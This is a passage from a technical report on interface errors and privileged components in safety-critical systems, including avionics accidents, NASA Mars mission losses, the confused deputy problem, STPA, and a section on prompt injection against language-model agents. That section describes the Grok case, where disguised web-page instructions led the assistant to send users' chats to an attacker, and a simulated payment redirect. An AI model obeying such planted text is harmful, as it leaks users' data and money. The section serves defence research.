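Partitioning does not help, because the flap controller is allowed to send this code and the display is allowed to read it. *Software partitioning for safety-critical airborne systems in practice* (Keuning, 2000) describes a partitioning kernel certified for a helicopter's avionics. It added only about 1% to the processor's load and 5% to memory use. The kernel controls which software can read and write each block of shared data. But where critical software reads data belonging to less critical software, Keuning leaves it to design and verification to show that the data is safe to use.

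A good interface document could state which meaning of "extended" applies, and the flap team would then have had to revise it. Fleming and Leveson say these documents cover how to exchange data but leave out the logic that produces the data. However, their own list of typical contents includes definitions of each data element.

It is hard to decide how much detail to include, because the sender's developers may not know which details matter to others. Suppose the weight function's developers start averaging its estimate over five minutes to stop the number on the cockpit display from flickering. The document still specifies a weight in tonnes once a second. In cruise, the aircraft burns perhaps 10 tonnes of fuel an hour, so the average lags the true weight by about 0.4 tonnes, within the half-tonne error the flight-control function can tolerate. But if the crew dumps fuel and the aircraft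 loses 2 tonnes a minute, the average will be 5 tonnes too high.

Bartley and Lingberg conclude that the receiving system's designers have to assess a change, because the sender's experts cannot judge its effects on other functions. Some organisations instead let the supplier of a component write the interface document without input from its users.

The FAA has known about the problem for some time. *Integrated Modular Avionics Approval Concerns*, a presentation for the agency by Bartley (2008), listed "erroneous assumptions regarding robust partitioning" among the agency's concerns. He also warned that integration tests are easy to overlook when the work is divided among many companies. In later guidance, the FAA (2017) tells developers to consider the software that a change affects as well as the software they modify, but they still have to identify the affected software.

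### The Boeing 747-400 at Johannesburg

All Boeing 747s retract the inner leading-edge flaps when the pilot moves the reverse-thrust handle, because the reversed airflow would shorten their life. On the 747-400, certified in 1989, Boeing made the flaps also retract if the aircraft was on the ground and the reversers on both inner engines, or both outer engines, signalled that they had unlocked.

On 11 May 2009, a 747-400 with 283 people on board took off from Johannesburg for London. According to the South African Civil Aviation Authority's *Boeing B747-400, G-BYGA* (2010), the thrust reverser on one inner engine sent an unlock signal at 126 knots. The other inner engine's reverser sent one at 160 knots, 10 knots above the take-off decision speed. Three seconds later, the flaps began to retract, as the logic specified.

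The aircraft left the ground at 176 knots without a significant part of its lift. The stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, started almost immediately. Eight seconds after lift-off, the aircraft had climbed only 56 feet. By then, the control logic had detected that it was airborne and was extending the flaps again. They were fully extended about 23 seconds after they had begun to retract. The first officer kept the aircraft flying throughout, and nobody was hurt.

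The reversers had not deployed but were sitting slightly too far back, possibly because low air pressure during maintenance had not pushed them fully forward. Their signals meant, at most, that they were not properly stowed, but the flap logic used them as evidence that reversed air was about to hit the flaps. This case is less clear-cut than the "flaps extended" example, because the authority calls the signals spurious. Its report is also inconsistent, since the summary says that one of the four locks on each engine had unlocked, while the findings say that the reversers did not unlock.

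Boeing already knew that the flaps could retract by mistake during take-off. On an earlier flight, objects left near a screen had touched the reverse-thrust lever, the flaps had retracted, and the crew had abandoned the take-off. In 1997, Boeing told operators to change the switches in the levers. The Johannesburg aircraft had this modification, but it did not address unlock signals from the reversers. The authority concluded that nobody had identified the danger when Boeing amended the retraction logic.

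The crew did not know that the flaps had retracted. The 747-400 alerts its crew when the flaps disagree with the lever, which would help in the hydraulic failure described earlier, but this automatic retraction appeared only as a barely visible colour change. The stall warning system made better use of the flap data. It registered the retraction and warned the crew at a lower angle of attack than it would have with the flaps extended. Cutting every connection to the flap system would have removed this protection too.

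Boeing's solution disconnected the reverser signal from the flap controller on 747-400s with the same make of engine, so that only the pilot's handle could retract the flaps. The FAA made the change mandatory. Boeing could remove the connection because its purpose was to make the panels last longer.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of a similar misunderstanding between two organisations. Lockheed Martin operated the spacecraft, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. The spacecraft used spinning wheels to control which way it faced. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel made the wheels build up momentum, so the spacecraft regularly fired its thrusters to slow them down. Each firing slightly changed its path.

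Ground software calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each thruster firing and put it in a file for JPL's navigators. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that the file gave impulses in pound-seconds, but the navigators read them as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so they underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45.

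Suppose the file gave an impulse of 10. The change in speed is the impulse divided by the spacecraft's mass, which was 629 kilograms at launch. The navigators would have calculated a change of 10 / 629, or about 1.6 centimetres per second, when the true change was 44.5 / 629, or about 7 centimetres per second. Such small errors added up over nine months, especially because the firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected.

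The navigators aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest point. An hour before arrival, their estimate had fallen to as low as 110 kilometres, still above the 80 kilometres that engineers thought the spacecraft could survive. When they later repeated the calculation with the right units, they got 57 kilometres.

Unlike the document in the flaps example, the interface specification was clear in requiring newton-seconds. According to NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used it properly. In this report's terms, the loss began with a development error, because the ground software did not meet its specification. The error still crossed the boundary between the organisations in a file that the navigators were supposed to receive.

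Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use the files after engineers fixed the formatting, the navigators saw signs that the impulses were too low. But they could directly measure only motion towards or away from the Earth, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to that. They discussed the discrepancy by email instead of reporting it formally.

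The spacecraft independently calculated its changes in speed, in the correct units, and sent them to Earth. NASA found that the navigators did not learn about these data until long after launch, and that an early comparison might have exposed the error.

### Listing the variables that controllers share

Fleming and Leveson propose looking for these mismatches systematically. Analysts first use STPA to look for unsafe commands that each controller might give. They then list every variable that appears in the process model, or internal picture, of more than one controller, and call these global process model variables.

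For each variable on the list, analysts compare how the controllers interpret it, how soon they need it to change, and how they respond. If the controllers' needs conflict, designers can change how the sender calculates the variable, how the receivers use it, or how often it is updated. They can also give crews a new procedure or calculate a separate variable for each receiver. Analysts then revisit the parts of the hazard analysis whose assumptions have changed.

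In the flaps example, Fleming and Leveson try defining "extended" as "at position 1 or beyond". This solves the display's problem but not the reverser controller's. They conclude that the system needs more variables. Sending "not up" and "at 1 or beyond" separately would satisfy both functions.

The method would probably catch the weight function's frozen estimate, which a check for freedom from interference can miss. The weight would be on the list because both the cockpit display and the flight-control function use it. An analyst would then find that the display can tolerate a frozen value during a fuel dump, but the flight-control function cannot. The method would not find 40 tonnes of missing cargo, because everyone agrees what "weight" means. It would probably have missed the Mars error too, since the specification and the navigators both used newton-seconds. Finding that error required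 checking the software's output.

Fleming and Leveson demonstrated the method by hand on three functions, an example they call trivial. They acknowledge that manual work could be a serious limitation on larger systems, though they expect software to help find shared variables. Other published uses of the variable comparison are hard to find.

Engineers have more experience with ordinary STPA. Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026), in *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, applied it to a stall warning system on a partitioned computer. They found 31 unsafe control actions and report that conventional methods had missed nine of them. But they did not describe comparing variables across functions, so their study does not test Fleming and Leveson's addition. The count of nine may also be too high. One example they highlight is an angle-of-attack error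 during extreme manoeuvres that the system does not report to the pilot, but their conventional assessment already listed unreported angle-of-attack errors as a catastrophic hazard.

### What more precise interfaces would catch

A programming language can attach units to numbers and prevent pound-seconds from being treated as newton-seconds. Developers can also define conditions more narrowly, for example by making "lever at 1" and "flaps at 1" different types of data, so that a program written to take one would reject the other. The table shows how far each measure might help in the cases above.

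| Case | Attaching units | Defining the condition exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Yes, if the number has the right label from the start | No, the specification was already exact |
| "Flaps extended" now read from the lever | No | Yes, the flap team would have to change the data type |
| Reverser signals on the 747-400 | No | Perhaps, if a reviewer asked why "not fully stowed" should retract the flaps |
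| Weight averaged over five minutes | No | Only if the definition limits the delay |

Unit labels can also be wrong. If a programmer copies a thruster's performance figure from a data sheet in pound-seconds and labels it newton-seconds, the software will accept it. The label would also have to stay attached when one organisation writes the number to a file and another reads it.

Behavioural contracts go further than data types by specifying what a component must do for the functions that use it. A contract could require the flap controller to report "not up" within a tenth of a second of the flaps starting to move. Fleming and Leveson criticise an earlier contract method, by Conmy and McDermid, for considering only faults and failures. Contracts can also describe normal behaviour, as this example does, but someone has to realise that the tenth of a second matters.

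If the weight function's contract specifies every delay and rounding rule, almost any improvement to the function will change the contract, and the developers of every receiving function will have to review the change. These reviews would undo much of the independence that makes IMA attractive to companies. But if the contract specifies too little, the weight team could introduce its five-minute average without anyone asking the flight-control team.

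## The confused deputy: privileged components acting on untrusted requests

In the accidents described so far, nobody chose the bad data to cause harm, but computer security researchers also have to consider inputs that an attacker chose for that purpose. They call a program a "confused deputy" if it has permissions its users lack and a user can trick it into misusing those permissions.

### The compiler and the billing file

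The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the software architect Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on language feature use to a file in SYSX called STAT. So that it could update STAT, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

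SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. The records were lost as follows:

1. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX. It could, so the check passed.
4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

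Hardy considered having the compiler check the file name, but found no good rule. Customers had sound reasons to send output to other directories. A rule against SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the compiler. A rule against BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the rule for every new one.

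The output code was correct until Tymshare granted the license, much as the cockpit display was safe until another team redefined "flaps extended". To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

Changing the operating system's rules did not work well either. Each new clause that let programs open more files created holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke working ones. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

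His diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. The customer lent it the authority to write the customer's files, and the license added authority over SYSX. Let *U* be the set of files the customer could write and *S* the files in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open a file *f* if

*f* ∈ *U* ∪ *S*

For debugging output, the system should have checked whether *f* ∈ *U*, and BILL would have failed that check. But the compiler had no way to specify which authority to apply.

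Tymshare added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. This would have protected BILL, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The call also did not cover the other kinds of permission that programs had.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes the problem more generally. To use a resource, a program must designate it, meaning indicate which resource it is requesting, and must have the authority to use it. Authority is ambient if a program exercises it without selecting it. Ordinary Unix file permissions are ambient because a program supplies only a file name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under.

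Many systems store permissions in access control lists, which record who may use each resource. Programs therefore need a separate way to designate a resource, usually a name, and people can supply that name whether or not they have permission to use the resource. In Miller's *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a 2026 mailing-list discussion, the computer scientist Alan Karp gave this definition: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

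A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource (designation) and permits its holder to use it (authority). An open file in Unix is close to a capability, because one program can pass it to another, which can then use the file without knowing its name.

With capabilities, the compiler would work like this:

1. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT and for nothing else in SYSX.
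2. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file.
3. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output.

The attack now fails at the second step. The customer may know the name BILL but has no capability for it, and cannot pass on a capability they do not have, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. The compiler does not need to check the name of the output file.

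Programmers still have to make the compiler use each capability for the right purpose. Miller and colleagues compare a careless program to someone who tries every key on a ring until one opens the door. A compiler that tried all its capabilities on every request could still be a confused deputy.

Web browsers have had the same problem as the compiler. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* explains that a browser attaches a user's login cookies to every request it sends to a site, even if a page from another site triggered it. A malicious page can therefore get the browser to act on the user's email account. The usual defence is for the email site to put an unguessable secret in its own forms and reject any request without it. The secret works like a capability because each request has to include it.

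### Close's argument about three parties

In *ACLs Don't* (2009), Tyler Close argued that access control lists cannot make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the information needed for the decision gets lost as messages pass between them. Close (2009) gave an example on a mailing list for web standards. A photo site and a printing site both keep files with the same storage service, which decides whether to allow a request by looking at which site sent it. They print a photo in three steps:

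1. The photo site asks the printing site for a new print job.
2. The printing site creates an empty file at the storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and replies with its address.
3. The photo site asks the storage service to copy the photo to that address.

A malicious printing site could reply with the address of one of the photo site's other pictures. The photo site would then send a request to overwrite that picture, and the storage service would allow it because the photo site owns the file. Nothing in the request shows that the address came from the printing site.

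Ian Hickson replied in the same discussion that the photo site was simply trusting potentially hostile input. Close asked what check it should have made. The photo site could refuse the addresses of its own pictures, but it might also have permission to write to other customers' files. It would have to keep track of all those files and who was entitled to name each one, which is the job it was relying on the storage service to do.

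Close's solution makes the addresses unguessable and lets anyone who knows an address use the file. The sites still exchange messages in the same format, but the printing site cannot refer to a picture unless somebody has given it the address.

His argument is convincing for access lists that check only the immediate sender. A storage service could also let the photo site specify that it was writing with the printing site's permission, much as Tymshare's programs could choose which authority to use. This would stop the attack, but only because the request would then include the information that an ordinary list leaves out.

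Later that year, Miller (2009) argued on the same list that all of the critics' objections to capabilities had been refuted. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple replied that refuting those objections did not settle how to design secure systems.

### What capabilities do not prevent

One long-standing objection is that programs can pass capabilities to each other without the system's involvement, so every program that receives one must be trusted to look after it. Miller and colleagues quote this objection from a 1997 paper by Wallach and others, and reply that a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, so designers can keep untrusted programs out of reach.

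That works for programs that don't need to communicate. The compiler has to communicate with its customers, and a bug could make it hand one of them the capability for STAT. Tymshare could limit the damage by giving the compiler a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes writes on to STAT and that Tymshare can switch off. Switching it off would disable every leaked copy of the capability, but someone would have to notice the leak first.

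A deputy can also do harm with authority that it is supposed to have. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that capabilities cannot prevent all such attacks. On their definition, a program is safe from confused deputy attacks if at least one of these holds for every location the attacker wants to change:

- Nothing the attacker does affects the location's final value.
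- The attacker could have written that value there directly.

They then give a one-line program that breaks this definition. Suppose the attacker can write to location *r*′ but not to *r*, and a privileged program runs

*r* := contents of *r*′

The attacker puts 42 in *r*′, and the program copies it to *r*. The program properly holds the capability for *r* and received no capability it should not have had. Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation, because the destination is already set in the program and the attacker influences only the value written. In Hardy's story the designation was explicit, because the customer chose the file. Capabilities prevent attacks that use explicit designation but not those that use implicit designation.

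Designers could forbid privileged code from holding capabilities for anything an attacker might want to change. Rajani and colleagues prove that this works, but say it makes the programming language "useless for almost all practical purposes". They instead propose tracking which parties' data influenced each value and blocking values with untrusted influences from reaching protected locations. This is close to Biba's integrity policy and needs exceptions for the same reason. If Tymshare charged by the size of the program compiled, for example, the customer's source code would have to influence the bill. Rajani and colleagues let programmers mark such code as endorsed, which exempts it from the guarantee.

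### Comparison with bad sensor data

On Qantas flight 72, the faulty sensor unit could not command the elevators, but its data led the flight control computers to push the nose down. Tymshare's customer could not overwrite the billing file but could get the compiler to do it. In both cases the isolation held, but a privileged component caused the damage.

Capabilities would not have helped on the A330, because the sensor unit did not choose what the computers acted on. The computers always moved the same elevators, and the bad data affected only how far they moved them. This matches the one-line program of Rajani and colleagues. The compiler's input, by contrast, included a request to write to a particular file.

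An attacker may also have crafted the request, so failure rates are a poor guide to risk. The A330 dived only because of a rare coincidence in the timing of two spikes. An attacker who controlled the readings could have produced that timing on any flight.

Checks designed for accidental faults are also weaker against an attacker. The checker suggested earlier for the weight function rejects any fall of more than 2 tonnes a minute. An attacker who knew this could lower the reported weight by 1.9 tonnes a minute until it was badly wrong.

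### Language-model agents

Security researchers now apply Hardy's idea to agents built on large language models. These agents read a user's request and decide which tools to call, such as ones that read files, send email or make payments. They often have the user's permissions while they read text that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in that text and the model follows them.

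Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are following, because all the text reaches them as a single sequence. He warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent connected to several services can easily end up with all three. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) points out that if those services include email and a command line, an instruction hidden in an email can trigger a command.

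David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by sending the program's own commands and the form's contents to the database separately. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like this, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

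This also limits how much capabilities can help. Hardy's compiler would keep its two capabilities apart because programmers wrote fixed code that used each for its own purpose, whereas the attacker's text is part of the input that determines how a language model uses its permissions.

David C therefore recommends limiting what a confused agent can do. He cites a rule that a model processing information from a party should have only that party's privileges. The rule resembles Biba's low-water mark policy and has a similar drawback, since an agent that had read a stranger's email could no longer send a reply from the user's account.

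Common software for building agents leaves much of this work to developers. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none checked whether a specific call, with its amount or account number, was authorised. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

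SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported in August that Rony Utevsky, a researcher at Adversa, had found a way to make Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant, leak users' chats and other personal information. When a user asked Grok to summarise a web page, it followed disguised instructions on the page and sent the user's data to an address the attacker controlled. Grok's operators had known about the flaw since June, but Grok was still leaking data when the article was published.

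Grok needed access to the user's chat to hold a conversation and to the web to read the page. Isolating it from other programs would have left it with both kinds of access.

### A capability-based defence for agents

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a defence that takes the decision about permissions away from the model:

1. The model proposes a tool call and selects a purpose from a fixed list.
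2. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, checks the call against rules the developers wrote.
3. If the call passes, the engine issues a signed token for that action and resource. The sample rule for sending money allows one payment within 30 seconds.
4. A gateway verifies the token before it passes the call to the tool.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao recognise that narrow tokens are not enough, because an attacker can change the details of a legitimate operation. AgentCap therefore also tracks where data came from. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the proposed recipient appears only in untrusted text, the engine refuses the payment. The model still designates the recipient by name, as Tymshare's customer designated the billing file, so much of the protection comes from the rules rather than the tokens.

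AgentCap was tested on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with two OpenAI models. The table shows the results without and with the defence. The last column gives the percentage-point drop in completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Fall in tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 |
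| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% | 3.9 |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% | 2.0 |

This is strong protection with modest drawbacks, and the zeros for GPT-5.4 are encouraging. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Mellafe Zuvic did, using a simpler gate called ScopeGate, which checks values such as account numbers against approved lists. A model playing the attacker received the reason for each failed call and tried again. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts, though this is a small sample.

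AgentCap did not stop every attack on GPT-4o. Some of the successful attacks aimed only to change what the model told the user, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. Others used details that the rules did not protect, or arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The sample rule for sending money protects the recipient but not the amount, so its provenance check would not catch a planted instruction to overpay the right person.

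Other defences have reduced usefulness more. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, checks each tool call according to where its data came from (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The paper's own system, which also tracks information flow, resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks.

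Stricter rules can also block what the user wants. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a new plumber's invoice, and the plumber's account number appears only on the invoice. AgentCap would refuse the payment if the developers labelled invoices as untrusted, but if they labelled them as trusted, a thief could get the money by forging an invoice.

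## Unsafe control actions and how they are found

AgentCap's rules and the A330's data checks could stop only the problems their designers had anticipated. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding problems in advance. It is based on Leveson's view that accidents result from inadequate control, so analysts start with the commands that people and software give rather than the parts that might break.

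### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, take an airliner's wheel brakes as their main example. A computer can apply these brakes automatically after landing. The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the aircraft leaving the runway. They reverse each hazard to get a constraint: the aircraft must stay on the runway.
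2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who and what controls the system. Commands go down the diagram, from the crew to the brake computer to the brakes, and feedback such as wheel speed comes back up.
3. They take each command in the diagram and ask when it would be hazardous. The answers are the unsafe control actions.
4. They look for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe command could fail to take effect.

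Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component when describing a hazard. An analyst who writes "brake failure" has already assumed a cause and may overlook others, such as working brakes that never receive a command.

The diagram shows the commands and feedback that components exchange, but usually not which parts sit close together or how a fire could spread. Concorde's tyres exchanged no commands or feedback with its fuel tanks, so an analyst relying on the diagram could easily have missed the danger the tyres posed to the tanks.

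### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The command "apply the brakes" is correct after landing but dangerous late in the take-off run, so analysts always record the context along with the command. They check each command for four types of problem. The table gives examples for the automatic brakes, each with an error in the computer's process model that could cause it.

| Type | Example | What the process model wrongly shows |
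|---|---|---|
| Not given | The computer does not brake after landing | The aircraft is still in the air |
| Given when unsafe | The computer brakes during a normal take-off | The aircraft has just landed |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The computer starts braking several seconds after touchdown | The aircraft is still in the air for those seconds |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer stops braking while the aircraft is still moving fast | The aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

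The last type applies only to commands that continue over time. A command of the wrong size, such as too little braking or more braking on one side than the other, counts as "given when unsafe".

Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists against it. For example, the crew can brake by hand if the computer does not, but they may notice too late. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method and point out that nobody would deliberately design the computer to miss a landing just because the crew could step in.

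People have process models too. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012 so softly, and in such a strong crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. In the control system's process model, the aircraft was still in the air, so the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots' process model was also wrong, because they assumed that the reversers had opened as usual. They increased engine power to stop faster, which pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

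A controller with a correct process model can still give an unsafe command if its rule for choosing commands is wrong. A correct command may also have no effect, for example because the brakes have lost hydraulic pressure. The fourth step also covers these cases.

### Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander, mentioned earlier as a case where the fault lay between the legs and the software, shows how the steps fit together. It was due to land on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board that the laboratory appointed, gives this as the probable sequence:

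1. The three legs unfold about 1,500 metres above the surface, while the lander is still on its parachute. The jolt makes a magnetic sensor in at least one leg switch on for a few hundredths of a second.
2. The software, which reads each sensor 100 times a second, gets two "on" readings in a row and records that the leg has touched down.
3. The signal ends, but nothing clears the record.
4. About a minute later, the radar detects that the lander is 40 metres up. The software tests the sensor by checking that it is off. It is, so it passes.
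5. The software now has a record of touchdown from a healthy sensor and permission to act on it, so it shuts down the engines.
6. The lander falls the rest of the way and hits the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

Nobody can confirm this, because the lander sent no data during its descent, a choice the project made to save money. The board had "little doubt" about the probable cause but could not rule out others. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists several that the board found plausible, including a loss of control and ground too rough for the lander's design.

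To analyse the command "shut down the descent engines", an analyst would fill in the four types like this:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software leaves the engines on after touchdown | The lander may tip over |
| Given when unsafe | The software shuts down the engines above the surface | The lander falls |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The software shuts down the engines more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown | The lander may tip over |
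| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply, because the software gives the command once | None |

Shutting down the engines above the surface is the one that probably destroyed the lander. Reversing it gives a constraint: the software must not shut down the engines until a leg has touched the ground. The software depends on sensors to detect the ground, so the analyst has to ask how its process model could wrongly show a landing. Tracing the signal around the control loop leads to these questions:

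- Can a sensor switch on without touching the ground? Yes, when its leg unfolds.
- Can the signal last long enough to count? Usually. In tests, the signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Two readings 10 milliseconds apart will always fit into a signal of 20 milliseconds or more. They fit into a 12-millisecond signal only if the first reading falls within its first 2 milliseconds, a chance of about one in five.
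- Does the record of touchdown disappear when the signal ends? No.
- Will anything else block the command? Only until the lander is 40 metres up.

The missing constraint is therefore that no reading from before that point may count as evidence of a landing. The lander's system requirements included nearly the same constraint, that sensor data should not be used until 12 metres above the surface, which the project later changed to 40. But the software requirements omitted it, so nobody tested for it. The software waited until 40 metres to act, but then acted on an old reading.

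Engineers fixed the problem on the next lander with one line of code that clears the record each time before the software checks the latest two readings.

The table also helps to rule out making the software wait for more "on" readings to prevent an early shutdown, because this would have risked a late one. To ignore a signal of 33 milliseconds, the software would have needed five "on" readings in a row, which span 40 milliseconds. The first reading might come 10 milliseconds after touchdown, so the software could take the full 50 milliseconds just to detect the landing.

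### Whether other methods would have found the flaw

Partitioning would not have helped, because every signal and command used its intended connection.

A failure-by-failure analysis would probably have missed the flaw too. In the usual method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part could fail and work out the effect on the system. The obvious failures of a touchdown sensor are sticking on and sticking off. If a sensor stuck off, the next leg to touch down would trigger the shutdown. The engineers tested a sensor stuck on, and the software correctly ignored it and used the others. According to JPL, this gave them some confidence that the software worked. But these sensors normally switch on briefly as their legs unfold, so a sensor that does this has not failed. An analyst could still have found the flaw by listing "brief false signal" as a failure.

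Fault tree analysis works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. After losing the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to draw up a fault tree for the Mars Polar Lander's landing. The tree included a touchdown sensor triggering too early, but the experts had no concerns after Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described the software's design and testing. Their final report is dated two days before the landing.

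STPA was therefore not the only method that could have exposed this hazard. The fault tree analysis raised the right question, but the experts accepted a description of what the software was meant to do. Analysts using STPA could have received the same reassurance, but the fourth step would have prompted them to ask how the software determined that it had landed. That question is more likely to reveal a record that is never cleared.

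They would also have needed to know about the brief signals. Engineers had seen these in a leg test on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, the software team reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. In 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring mistake kept the software from receiving the sensors' signals. They corrected the wiring and checked it by pushing up on the feet, but did not unfold the legs again.

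An engineer eventually found the flaw by accident while testing the next lander. The engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down before the landing.

Leveson and Thomas say the software engineers decided to start reading the sensors early to even out the processor load. According to JPL, the system requirements specified the early start because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on earlier missions. JPL's account fits Leveson's argument better than her own version does, since a sensible requirement about processor load helped create a hazard in the landing.

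### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. Such a test would be very good evidence, because nobody can change the cause of the accident afterwards to fit the analysis. But the handbook gives no details and refers readers to workshop presentations.

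The published comparisons are less one-sided. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Every group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, applying each method to a different system. The three systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

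| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but took the longest, which contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners. It produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

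The design was fair, since every group used every method and every method covered every system. But each group handed in one joint list for each method, so there were only nine lists to compare, three per method. The methods' shares of the requirements add up to 100%, so the count must include duplicates unless no two methods produced the same requirement. A count with duplicates measures how much each method produced, not what proportion of the correct requirements it found, and nobody had a complete list of correct requirements to check against.

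Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference. They applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system and compared the results with an STPA analysis of it that some of them had published in 2014. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. According to their list, 11 of the hazards from STPA matched 13 from FMEA, because FMEA had split two of them more finely. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results, although STPA described the causes in more detail, especially delayed or missing messages.

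Those eight extra hazards show that STPA does not always find everything the older methods do. However, the study gives some support to the narrower claim that matters most here, that STPA is better at finding hazards from interactions. The percentages that Sulaman and colleagues report imply that both methods found three such hazards, STPA alone found two more, and FMEA alone found none. These numbers are too small to be conclusive.

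Two other comparisons favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, which examines what would happen if each function went wrong, and concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy systems. McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, compared STPA with three other systems-based methods on an invented workplace. They counted each method's hits and false alarms against a benchmark list of risks. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. But a different analyst used each method, so STPA may have done well because its analyst was more skilled.

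### Criticisms and replies

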